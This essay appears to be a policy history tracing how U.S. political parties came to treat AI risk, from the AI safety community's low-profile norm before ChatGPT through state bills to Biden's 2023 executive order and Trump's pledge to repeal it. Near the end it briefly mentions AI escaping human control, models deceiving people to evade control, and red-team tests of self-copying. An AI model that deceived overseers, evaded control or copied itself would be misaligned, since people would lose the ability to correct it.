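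Karnofsky saw a similar problem with some of his own potential grants. If Open Philanthropy paid people to study how criminals or dictators might misuse advanced AI, those people would have an incentive to draw as much attention to the subject as possible. He thought regulation at the time would probably be unhelpful, because it could slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

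These passages do not mention party division. Karnofsky feared that governments would pass rules before they were needed, which is almost the opposite of fearing that a party split will stop legislators from passing needed safeguards. Both fears are reasons to avoid publicity, but once someone decides that it is time to regulate, Karnofsky's mostly disappears and a party split becomes more worrying.

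The post is good evidence for the low-profile norm, but no evidence that fear of partisanship lay behind it. Karnofsky also did not favour complete silence. He was interested in funding institutions that would publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should regulate AI, even if the institutions only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. He hoped to get more people interested in reducing the risks without making AI seem more threatening than beneficial.

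Most of the effort went into talking to experts, though. Open Philanthropy's staff requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, trying especially hard to find sceptics, and 25 of these conversations took place. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. If researchers were this open to persuasion in private, Karnofsky had a good reason to avoid public statements that would annoy them.

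Worry about acting too early seems to have been common among people interested in AI policy. A reader who replied to a 2017 post about careers in the field referred to a "wide consensus" about acting prematurely, and was concerned that ill-conceived early actions can have effects that are hard to undo. Partisanship could be one such effect, since parties seldom switch sides on an issue, but so could bad regulation or a damaged relationship with researchers.

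### Seth Baum on industry and doubt

By 2018, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had all made widely reported remarks about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, considered how the subject might become politicized because of its growing importance. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s tried to avoid regulation by promoting the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming.

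Baum found only hints of this in AI. Some computer scientists seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, because earlier booms in AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. A few technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, had dismissed the danger and had a commercial reason to do so. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects to build general AI had found only two that dismissed the risks.

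He thought a campaign of doubt could work even better for AI than it had for tobacco or fossil fuels. The people who know most about the risk also build the technology, as if tobacco growers did the research on lung cancer. The science is also less settled than climate science, because predictions about superintelligence depend on poorly understood notions of intelligence, while climate projections depend on fairly simple physics. Some of the companies with a motive to spread doubt, such as Facebook and Google, also run the services people use to get their information.

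Political parties play only a small part in Baum's argument. He cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, which found that they mostly held liberal views but opposed government regulation. He also noted that employees of AI companies gave mainly to Democrats, while the companies themselves had recently shifted their donations towards Republicans. From this he concluded that companies might support a campaign of doubt even if the people who developed their AI opposed it. He did not predict that Republicans and Democrats would take opposite sides.

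If Baum was right about the cause, keeping a low profile would not protect AI risk from politicization, just as it would not have protected a carbon tax from oil lobbyists. Baum suggested building a scientific consensus about superintelligence and publicizing it, which is roughly the opposite of keeping a low profile. Baum also suggested persuading companies, before they had settled on a policy, not to fund doubt, and following the best methods for debunking falsehoods.

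But his companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), is closer to the low-profile norm. In it, he argues that preventing false beliefs is much easier than correcting them. He describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction when asked about it directly, but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. If beliefs about AI are as hard to correct, a badly reported warning could do damage that a later explanation would not fully repair. Speaking to the public early and clearly might prevent that damage, but staying out of public debate might also prevent it.

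Baum's first suggestion for preventing misinformation was to educate prominent people, such as scholars, celebrities and journalists, on the subject. He listed the audiences for misinformation roughly in order of importance and put the general public last, because private companies did most of the research and it was unclear how much the public mattered. People who followed this advice might well have talked mainly to experts, but they would have done so because experts had more influence, not because the public would split by party.

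### The LessWrong post and Andrew Yang

The clearest statement of the partisan worry before 2023 is the LessWrong post *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*, the source of the one-sentence version of the argument. It was probably written in 2018 or 2019, since it calls Mason's 2018 book *Uncivil Agreement* recent and its author returned to the discussion in early 2020. The author claimed no special knowledge and estimated spending about an hour thinking and two hours writing.

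The author had never seen anyone else say that AI safety should not become polarized like climate change, and wondered whether the point was too obvious to mention. Another possible explanation is that neither party was talking about AI safety. Several of the most famous people in science and business had warned about AI by then, apparently without causing either party to take a position, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the fear. But their warnings may not have reached enough voters to interest politicians, so we can infer little from this period about what would happen if AI safety became a major issue.

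The post also stops short of recommending silence as a way to prevent polarization. Its author had read elsewhere that promoting AI safety to the public was dangerous because the message would get distorted. People who accepted that reason could avoid polarization easily, since they would not be doing much public outreach anyway. Those who thought politicians had to hear about AI safety from voters would need to make it part of the national conversation without letting it become partisan. The author did not choose between these strategies, and planned to write separately about complications a friend had raised over whether polarization would be bad at all.

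In early 2020 the commenter who thought that polarization "seems inevitable" asked the author for further thoughts. The author wondered why a fight between climate activists and oil companies had become a fight between parties, instead of everyone losing interest in the climate. One possible answer drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that liberals and conservatives emphasize different moral concerns. Protecting people from harm appeals especially to the left, while Republicans were already friendlier to big business. But the author noted that this explanation did not fit perfectly, since environmentalism also involves a concern for purity, which Haidt associates more with conservatives.

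The author was not yet worried about AI companies, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and to some extent Facebook had publicly accepted concerns about safety instead of fighting them. But one party could still take up the issue first and provoke the other. The author's example was Andrew Yang, a businessman who had just dropped out of the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. Yang had campaigned mainly on the loss of jobs to automation, and proposed giving every adult $1,000 a month in response. If he had won the nomination, the author wrote, President Trump might have taken the opposite position on AI, and Trump's supporters might have become sceptical of AI risk. The author thought this might be an argument against Yang.

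The Yang example is plausible given what happened to Republican opinion on climate change under Obama, but it involves a lot of guesswork. Trump could have attacked Yang's monthly payments without mentioning dangerous AI, because the two subjects had little to do with each other. He could also have promised workers more protection from automation than Yang did.

The example also suggests that keeping quiet may not prevent polarization. Yang took up AI for his own reasons, and AI safety people could not have stopped him by avoiding journalists. They could have asked him to say less about AI or looked for a Republican who would say the same things, but either would have required more contact with politicians.

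The commenter proposed another explanation for the silence. AI companies might have won over the more optimistic people concerned about AI risk and intimidated the more pessimistic ones, who wanted to stop or slow AI development. In this explanation, the pessimists knew they would lose an open political fight, so they were building a stronger public case while they waited for an opportunity. The commenter thought the truth was probably somewhere between this and the author's more positive view of the companies.

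The author was surprised that people who wanted to slow down AI might feel pressure not to say so, and had assumed that nobody discussed the idea because it was so clearly unrealistic. So two people who had thought about the politics of AI explained others' silence differently, and neither attributed it to fear of a party split.

### Effective altruists and American polarization

The partisan worry appeared on the EA Forum a few months later. On 19 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Alfred Dreyfus asked what would happen to effective altruism if American politics became far more hostile (*EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization*, Dreyfus 2020). He put the chance that polarization would get much worse at no less than about 10%. He mainly worried that people would no longer be able to discuss controversial ideas freely, a danger he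 compared to the Chinese Cultural Revolution. Several commenters found the comparison overblown because the Cultural Revolution took place under a dictatorship and killed huge numbers of people.

AI takes up only a paragraph of the post. Dreyfus suggested that one side of politics might become associated with the safety of highly capable AI, and that the other would then become sceptical of the risks. He thought this had happened with climate change and to some extent with COVID-19. Before 2020 people had rarely discussed pandemics in partisan terms, and he thought the nonpartisan discussion of AI safety was also "unlikely to last".

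The COVID-19 pandemic is an awkward precedent for people who want to keep AI risk out of public debate. Experts had prepared for pandemics for decades with little attention from voters, yet masks and business closures became partisan issues within months of the virus's arrival. If a disaster or a new technology can suddenly make a subject widely known, advocates can keep it quiet only until then, and their silence leaves most voters with no opinion except the one they get from their party.

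Dreyfus did not recommend silence either. The remedies in *EA considerations regarding increasing political polarization* include moving to other countries, such as Japan, and having effective altruists who worked at Google and Facebook use their influence to improve online discussion. He also wanted more research done soon, because he expected political pressure to distort any later analysis.

In reply, one commenter dismissed all of these concerns. The commenter did not think AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was any more politically exposed than other subjects, except through a "vague resentment towards silicon valley elites". The commenter said that most people would never understand alignment well enough to have an opinion, and that sensible people across the political spectrum would agree that the work of effective altruists was good, or at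 least harmless.

The claim about understanding is weak, because voters can take a side without understanding the subject. Americans who blamed the greenhouse effect on a hole in the atmosphere still took sides. The remark about Silicon Valley is more interesting. People on the left and the right can resent technology companies for different reasons, which might keep the issue nonpartisan even if it became very heated.

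Another commenter supported the reply by citing the economist Robin Hanson, who compares politics to a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls along a few familiar ropes, such as higher or lower taxes. Hanson advises anyone who wants to improve policy to pull a rope sideways, by proposing a change that neither team has an opinion about, because few people will resist. AI safety looked like a sideways pull in 2020, when neither party had a position on it. But, as with quiet lawmaking in Congress, the advice works best when no powerful group stands to lose.

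The same commenter argued that if effective altruists waited for strong evidence that polarization was hurting their movement, it might by then be much harder to stop than it would have been to prevent. But writing about the danger could also draw the attention of people fighting over cultural issues. This second point is probably the most direct argument in the discussion for saying less in public. It concerned effective altruism as a whole, not AI risk in particular, and the commenter was unsure which side to take.

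Another contributor recalled that leading effective altruists had advised against drawing too much attention to ideas that most people did not find respectable. The contributor thought the risks were angry protests at conferences, less favourable press and the loss of prominent allies. An organisation can have all these problems even if neither political party has a position on its work.

Many effective altruists also disliked party politics in general. In 2020 someone posted on the EA Forum about efforts to support Democrats in that year's elections, and other users downvoted the post almost to zero within 12 hours. The writer replaced it with two posts, and in one of them, *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, conceded that the first version had misjudged the forum's mood. The episode didn't involve AI, but a community that reacts this way would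 probably also be uncomfortable with a party championing AI safety, even without a theory about how issues become polarized.

### How common the partisan worry was

In early 2020 the commenter who revived the discussion on LessWrong looked for other posts about the politics of AI risk and found none on either forum. The original poster doubted that the forums' search tools were reliable, and neither of them mentioned Baum's papers. Both had a strong interest in the subject, but apparently neither had come across an established argument that AI safety people should avoid publicity because of party politics. If the argument had been common knowledge, one of them would probably have heard of it.

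Effective altruists also wrote little about polarization in general. A list from around 2021 of their writings on the subject included only five works. One was Dreyfus's post, and two of the others were about electoral reform and ways to evaluate political interventions.

The people who expressed the worry about polarization most clearly did not use it as their main reason for silence. The LessWrong post presented less outreach as one way to avoid polarization, and Dreyfus looked for other remedies. The complete argument is that public attention would lead to a party split, so it is better to persuade experts quietly, but it has to be assembled from pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Fear of premature regulation and of hostile researchers is better documented as a motive for the low-profile norm, since the head of a major funder explained it in detail and connected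 it directly to publicity.

But the published record probably understates how many AI safety people worried about partisanship, though nobody can say by how much. People who believe an idea is dangerous to publicize have a good reason not to publish their thoughts about it, and some may have discussed the political parties in private or in unpublished strategy documents. A handful of posts and papers also doesn't represent everything that AI safety people wrote in books and career advice.

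Recollections from after 2022 can fill only part of this gap. Someone who recalls in 2025 that colleagues used to worry about polarization has since watched politicians argue about AI for several years, and could easily remember a vague dislike of politics as a specific prediction about Democrats and Republicans. An email or meeting note from before ChatGPT would be much better evidence than a sincere memory.

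## AI policy and party before ChatGPT

Most Americans knew little about AI before ChatGPT. In a 2017 poll cited in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, nearly half said they were unfamiliar with it. A year later, a survey by GovAI, a research group then part of the University of Oxford, found that most people did not think Google Search or Facebook's photo tagging used AI. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed that AI needed careful management, but they already disagreed about some of its uses and about how strictly the government should regulate it. In 2021, Colorado's legislators split along party lines over an AI bill that few voters had probably heard of. If publicity is what makes an issue partisan, these divisions should not have appeared while AI was so obscure.

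### Voters in 2018

The best early evidence about voters comes from GovAI's survey of 2,000 adults in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 41% supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, education, income, religion and experience with technology. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) listed Republicans among the less supportive groups, along with women, low earners and people aged 73 or older, who were mostly the people least likely to design AI and most likely to suffer from it.

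In 2025 a Republican White House opposed AI regulation, even though Republican voters had been more worried about AI than Democrats in Pew's 2023 survey. Someone who expected parties to follow their voters might have predicted in 2019 that Republicans would become the more cautious party on AI.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that party made little difference to how important people thought it was to manage AI well. Each person saw five of 13 challenges, which included data privacy, self-driving cars and cyber attacks, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each one carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The average rating for every challenge was between 2 and 3. In a statistical model, Democrats' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Republicans', a gap small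 enough to be due to chance. In the same model, people aged 73 or older gave ratings 0.44 points higher than people under 38, and people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave ratings 0.35 points lower than everyone else.

The list of challenges also included failures of AI in the military or in critical infrastructure that could kill at least 10% of all humans. People considered this one of the least likely of the 13. Another question was about a future AI that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. About 12% expected its effects to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, while 5% expected them to be extremely good. But when people compared AI with 14 other global risks over the next ten years, such as food crises and terrorist attacks, they placed it among the less likely and less harmful.

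A minority already feared a catastrophe while most people in AI safety were avoiding publicity, but most Americans considered AI a minor worry. GovAI called the difference between experts' and the public's views of AI risk "a fruitful area for efforts to educate the public". GovAI belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the main centres of research on AI risk, so even there not everyone preferred a low profile.

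The survey included an experiment in which some participants read a message about AI's threat to humanity before answering questions about military spending on AI and cooperation with China. Zhang and Dafoe found that the message did not change participants' policy preferences overall. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to discuss AI risk in public, but the average could also stay the same if Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, as Kahan's cultural groups did when they read about nanotechnology.

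Specific uses of AI already divided the parties. Zhang and Dafoe note that Democrats opposed police use of facial recognition much more than Republicans did, and that several heavily Democratic cities and states had adopted or proposed moratoriums on it. In 2019 Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees and outside groups protested about two of its members. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

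News outlets had also begun to cover facial recognition in partisan ways. Jacobson and colleagues cite a study that found left-leaning outlets more likely to emphasize the technology's risks, and right-leaning ones more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuse by authoritarian governments abroad. But the parties were still far from having fixed positions on AI. The same paper cites a survey in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to let the police use AI to predict crime, even though they trusted the police less.

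### What state legislators wanted

Congress did little to regulate AI in these years, so most legislative activity was in the states, which considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices replied (about 2%), although they represented 44 states. The legislators who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

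Legislators from both parties took AI's risks seriously. Nearly all (96%) thought AI needed careful management. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said its social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks not too difficult to address. Overall, 65% of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

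That last result is weaker than it sounds because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A party gap of less than roughly 18 points would not have been statistically significant. Given the survey, a gap as wide as the one on climate change is very unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

When the questionnaire asked how governments should oversee AI, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans chose formal regulation. Most other Republicans wanted governments to monitor AI companies and offer incentives without formally regulating them, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Some Republicans therefore seem to have wanted regulation to start immediately without wanting formal rules. Republicans were also less supportive than Democrats, by about 31 points, of giving governments more staff and expertise to deal with AI.

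They also disagreed about some uses of AI. The table shows the share of legislators in each party who thought the risks of a use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Recommending news and products | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
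| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |

Democrats and Republicans differed most on weapons and policing, which they had argued about for decades. Legislators who already had opinions about the police could apply them to predictive policing without guidance from a party leader. Self-driving cars raise serious questions about safety and jobs, but neither party had an established position to apply to them.

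These legislators' main disagreement about AI had little to do with party, though. The researchers ran a principal component analysis, which looks for patterns in people's answers across many questions, on the 91 questionnaires with complete answers to 12 key questions. The strongest pattern accounted for 54% of the variation and ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation. Party featured mainly in the second pattern, which accounted for 21%.

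### Five bills in three states

Legislators do not always vote the way they answer surveys, so Jacobson and colleagues also studied hearings, debates and votes. State legislatures passed 19 measures aimed specifically at AI between 2019 and 2022. Most promoted AI, created a body to study it or built the state's own expertise. Only six set new rules, and the researchers examined five of those.

| Bill | What it required | How the parties voted |
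|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI analyses a video job interview | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Tests by insurers for discrimination in their use of AI | Party-line vote |
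| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on buying facial recognition for police and schools, and rules for its use | Republicans divided |

The researchers explain these votes with their four partisan triggers: how a bill defines the problem, which policy tool it uses, who backs it and which policy area it falls under. Idaho's bill is the clearest example of how redefining the problem can win unanimous support for a disputed bill.

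Some courts use software to estimate how likely defendants are to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. The original Idaho bill would have required evidence that such software was free of bias. Its supporters argued that these tools could bring racial bias into decisions about release. One representative replied that the software did not consider race or nationality. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers said the bill was a solution in search of a problem. He argued that the real injustice was cash bail, which keeps defendants who can't pay in jail, and that the bill would obstruct a possible replacement.

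The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then emphasized bias less and secrecy more. He argued that nobody could know how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that the public should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators then removed the requirement to show that the software was unbiased and kept the public's right to inspect it, with no exception for trade secrets. After this change, both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

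Chaney also had help from bail insurers, an industry that AI threatened. They lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped to draft and amend the bill. The industry's involvement makes the unanimous vote weaker evidence of shared principles, but it also shows that Republicans' sympathy for business can favour AI regulation when an established industry wants protection from the technology.

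Illinois shows how agreement can weaken as a law becomes more demanding. The 2019 bill only required employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI and get their consent. A House committee passed it without debate, and Chamber of Commerce representatives registered their support. On the House floor, a Republican approvingly called it a "personal protection bill".

Two years later, legislators amended the law to require some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. One Republican argued that the requirement was a minimal burden, with no fee or application, and would help the state learn how AI affected hiring. Other legislators thought it was too much to ask of small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment.

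Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement in Illinois was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may have accepted it because it let employers use AI at little cost. One Democrat worried that requiring employers to notify applicants would help them justify using the software without preventing racial discrimination. If so, legislators agreed on AI because they had not yet had to make difficult decisions about it.

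Largely the same Colorado legislators considered the two bills in consecutive years. The 2021 bill dealt with insurers whose use of AI might discriminate against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators argued about the extent of racial bias in insurance and whether regulation or the market was the better remedy, then voted along party lines.

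The facial recognition bill of 2022 also raised concerns about racial discrimination, but alongside several others. Six academics testified in support. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience. The state's association of police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were clear rules. Some Republicans who had vocally opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

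### What the triggers explain

Jacobson and colleagues introduce the term "subsystem shopping" for a tactic they see in these cases. A policy subsystem is the set of politicians, interest groups and familiar arguments around a policy area such as education or criminal justice. AI does not clearly belong to any one subsystem, so an advocate can try to place a bill in the area where it will meet the least party conflict. In venue shopping, by contrast, advocates choose the institution, for example a court instead of a legislature.

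Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so the debate over it was not only about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the Idaho bill became interested, because it now seemed to be about the state's use of AI in general.

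The cases don't show which trigger matters most, since several usually changed at once. But the strictness of a policy can't be the whole explanation. Colorado's pause on facial recognition received more Republican votes than its insurance law, even though the insurance law was less strict and relied on insurers to test themselves and report the results. Demands for transparency attracted both parties more easily than claims about racial discrimination did. Who paid for the rules probably mattered too, because the insurance law imposed costs on a large, well-organized industry, while the facial recognition law mainly restricted public agencies.

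The insurance vote fits Jochim's finding that obscure issues divide Congress when organized groups compete over them. It also counts against the idea that an issue becomes partisan only after the public notices it, since in Colorado it was enough that lobbyists and civil rights groups knew what was in the bill.

The researchers examined only bills that passed, which probably makes the period look less partisan than it was. Where the parties shared power, a serious party fight would usually have killed a bill and so kept it out of the sample. Colorado's insurance bill could pass on a party-line vote because Democrats controlled both chambers.

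### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Researchers surveyed local officials around the country in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more about what governments should do about AI than about its likely effects. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and more consistently in both years, but Republican support rose from a minority to a majority between the surveys.

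Public attention to AI grew enormously between the two surveys, and Republican officials moved towards the Democrats' position, the opposite of what people who feared publicity would have expected. Unlike many of the state bills, the survey also covered AI safety policies. However, local governments have hardly any power over the companies that develop advanced AI, so these officials could favour regulation without having to write it.

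A year is also short compared with the decade or so voters took to divide over climate change. The local officials' answers are better evidence of the effects of attention before national leaders have taken clear sides than after.

### Why silence about AI risk does not explain the calm

There is little reason to credit the low-profile norm with whatever bipartisanship there was before ChatGPT, even though AI safety people mostly avoided publicity and the parties mostly avoided a fight. The state laws concerned hiring, insurance, bail and facial recognition, not the possibility that advanced AI could kill large numbers of people. These are topics in AI ethics, whose researchers and activists focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance and did not avoid publicity. Civil rights groups testified at public hearings, and protests over facial recognition and Google's ethics board made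 the news.

The details of the proposals and the interests of the groups affected explain these votes better than publicity does. If a lack of publicity had kept the parties together, these more publicized subjects should have divided them more consistently. But the facial recognition proposal won votes from both parties in Colorado, while the one on insurance pricing, a little-known issue, divided them completely.

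The low-profile norm may still have kept either party from taking up AI risk first, though surveys can't show whether it did. None of the five bills was a serious proposal on catastrophic risk, so there are no votes to show whether legislators would have agreed on one.

The triggers suggest that a bill on AI risk would have had some advantages. Extinction was a new problem that neither party had claimed, and academics could have explained it, since both parties were willing to listen to them about AI's ethical and security effects. Winning support from both parties for the remedies would have been harder. A licensing system for advanced AI would need formal rules and expert staff to enforce them, and a year before ChatGPT, Republican legislators were already much less willing than Democrats to support either.

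## Public attention and the first party cues, 2023 to January 2025

AI risk stopped being an obscure subject within about six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

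People who feared a partisan split could no longer hope to prevent one by avoiding journalists, and they began to argue about which audience to win over first. Meanwhile, President Biden and Donald Trump gave voters their first clear party cues on AI.

### Which side to court

*Catching the Eye of Sauron*, a 2023 LessWrong post, criticized how AI safety people, especially Yudkowsky, were handling the attention of the general public, which the title likens to the gaze of Tolkien's villain. Several commenters discussed how to avoid a split along party lines, and they mostly assumed that somebody would speak to the public.

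One commenter wanted someone to explain AI safety in conservative language on Fox News and similar programmes. That person would compare superhuman AI to an immigrant from an alien world who took everyone's jobs, and the race to build it to a second cold war. Someone else would go on liberal programmes at the same time and warn that AI could make fascism or the worst excesses of capitalism permanent. If this worked, each party's supporters would hear the same warning from their own side, an approach that the research on party cues supports. But television clips often reach people outside the intended audience, and a liberal who saw only the conservative version might well conclude that AI safety was a right-wing cause.

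Other commenters wanted to focus on the left. One argued that conservatives were already suspicious of AI because ChatGPT seemed politically biased, and that if advocates won over the right, the left would dismiss the subject as a right-wing delusion. Another feared that the left was coming to see AI safety as a trick by billionaires to make their products look powerful. This commenter suggested presenting extinction in terms of social justice, as something rich men in Silicon Valley were about to inflict on the poor.

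A few people thought a party split might be acceptable. One called avoiding polarization "a fool's game", because a party fight at least gains the support of half the population. Someone else replied that half would be enough to make researchers feel important, but not enough to get the policies they needed. The Senate's 60-vote threshold supports this objection.

When one commenter struggled to name a major issue that had not become partisan, another pointed out that such issues are hard to remember because they disappear from politics. Nobody campaigns on whether murder should be illegal, for example. Anyone who judges the risk of polarization from current controversies will therefore overestimate how often new issues divide the parties.

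A second LessWrong post, *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, proposed that Yudkowsky give an interview to Beck, a conservative broadcaster with a large audience. According to the post, Beck had recently made two hour-long segments on AI, talked about human extinction without embarrassment, cited Yudkowsky and seemed to favour a pause in American AI development on national security grounds. Its author hoped an interview would reach retirees who vote and write to their member of Congress.

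The bluntest objection came from a commenter who said that no cause can win the support of both major parties, citing COVID-19. The commenter argued that AI safety needed the left because it required the government to act against an industry's wishes, and that support from the right would "automatically decrease" support from the left. Another user offered hostility to China and support for Ukraine against Russia as counterexamples, but a third doubted that Republicans supported Ukraine.

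The Ukraine example became weaker in April 2024, when more House Republicans voted against a large package of aid for Ukraine than voted for it. The China example held up much better. When Kamala Harris accepted the Democratic presidential nomination that August, she promised that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century", as GZERO Media reported, and few Republicans would have disagreed. So not every cause belongs to one party. But the agreement on China did little to help AI safety, because opponents of regulation could argue that safeguards would let China get ahead.

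Some users wanted to accept invitations from both conservative and liberal programmes, or to start with neutral ones. One proposed that experts decline the interview and brief Beck privately, which would have applied the low-profile norm to a broadcaster. Another joked that if Yudkowsky went on Beck's programme often enough and a more moderate researcher went on a liberal one, the right would put the chance of extinction at 99% and the left at 20%. The parties would then disagree widely about the risk, but both would still have good reason to want safeguards.

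People who argued in 2023 about which party might reject AI safety did not know which party would take it up. One commenter expected an appearance on Beck's programme to do harm by making AI safety look conservative and hastening polarization. In July 2025 another user asked whether the commenter still thought so, now that AI safety seemed more likely to become a liberal or anti-Trump cause. The commenter, who had by then been on the programme, thought the original objection was probably wrong.

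### AI ethics against AI safety

The open letter of March 2023 also revived a quarrel among people who already worried about AI. Researchers in AI ethics complained that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored the harm AI companies were already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), first circulated in December 2023, tried to calm this quarrel before the political parties could make use of it.

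The paper describes each side's complaints about the other. AI ethics people accused AI safety people of coming from a narrow range of backgrounds, placing allies in influential positions, and helping companies advertise how powerful their products were. AI safety people felt their critics answered serious arguments with insults, and they compared working only on present harms to rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

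Bristow and colleagues think one of the main disagreements between people in AI safety and AI ethics is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many in AI safety expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while many in AI ethics consider it negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Their disputes over money and urgency largely follow from that. The two groups also have different values, since AI safety people tend to think about the total number of people affected, including future generations, while AI ethics people give priority to those who are already disadvantaged. But both distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations.

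The paper warns that if everyone sees AI policy as a contest between two camps, partisan politics could take over the debate and cause "regulatory deadlocks and acrimonious culture wars". As positions line up with group membership, there are fewer "surprising validators", people who support an idea that their own side is expected to reject. Unlike in the older fear of polarization, the cause here is a fight among experts, which public attention only makes worse. Bristow and colleagues want members of each camp to say publicly when the other is right and to test disputed claims together, rather than stay silent.

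According to the paper, the dispute had not yet fully split along party lines, because some people on both left and right took uncontrollable AI seriously and others on both sides did not. The subject was already sensitive enough that the paper leaves out some references and the names of people who commented on drafts.

In the Glenn Beck discussion, someone remarked that stopping algorithms from discriminating by race sounded like a Democratic cause, whereas preventing human extinction did not belong to either party. The Biden administration adopted both causes. If Democrats had instead adopted the first and mocked the second, Republicans might have picked up the second, and the quarrel might have become partisan.

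### Biden's order and Trump's repeal

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. A president can issue such an order to federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), combined proposals on AI safety and AI ethics.

The safety part dealt with "dual-use foundation models", large, general-purpose systems that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyber attacks, or deceiving people to evade human control. The last example is AI risk in the strict sense. Companies developing these models had to report to the government their training plans, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers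 look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government published its own guidance on red-teaming, the results had to cover any tests of whether a model could copy itself.

The order provisionally based its reporting thresholds on computing power. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full theoretical speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order.

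These duties only required companies to report, so a company could tell the government that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. To impose even these duties without Congress, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

The ethics part was broader. Biden said that AI policy had to fit his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and cited his earlier order on racial equity. He also promised workers a say in how employers used AI, including through collective bargaining. According to Defense One (2024), the results by the following July included guidance on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes.

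Jacobson and colleagues' four partisan triggers were all present. Biden defined the problem partly as racial discrimination, used formal government requirements, and extended the policy to civil rights and labour. He was also the policy's most prominent backer, and a Democrat about to run for re-election.

Trump responded quickly, telling a rally in Iowa that December, "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" (The Washington Times, 2024). He added that on his first day in office he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

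The Republican Party (2024) platform, adopted on 8 July 2024, has two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In their platform, the Democrats called for rules that would catch up with the pace of innovation.

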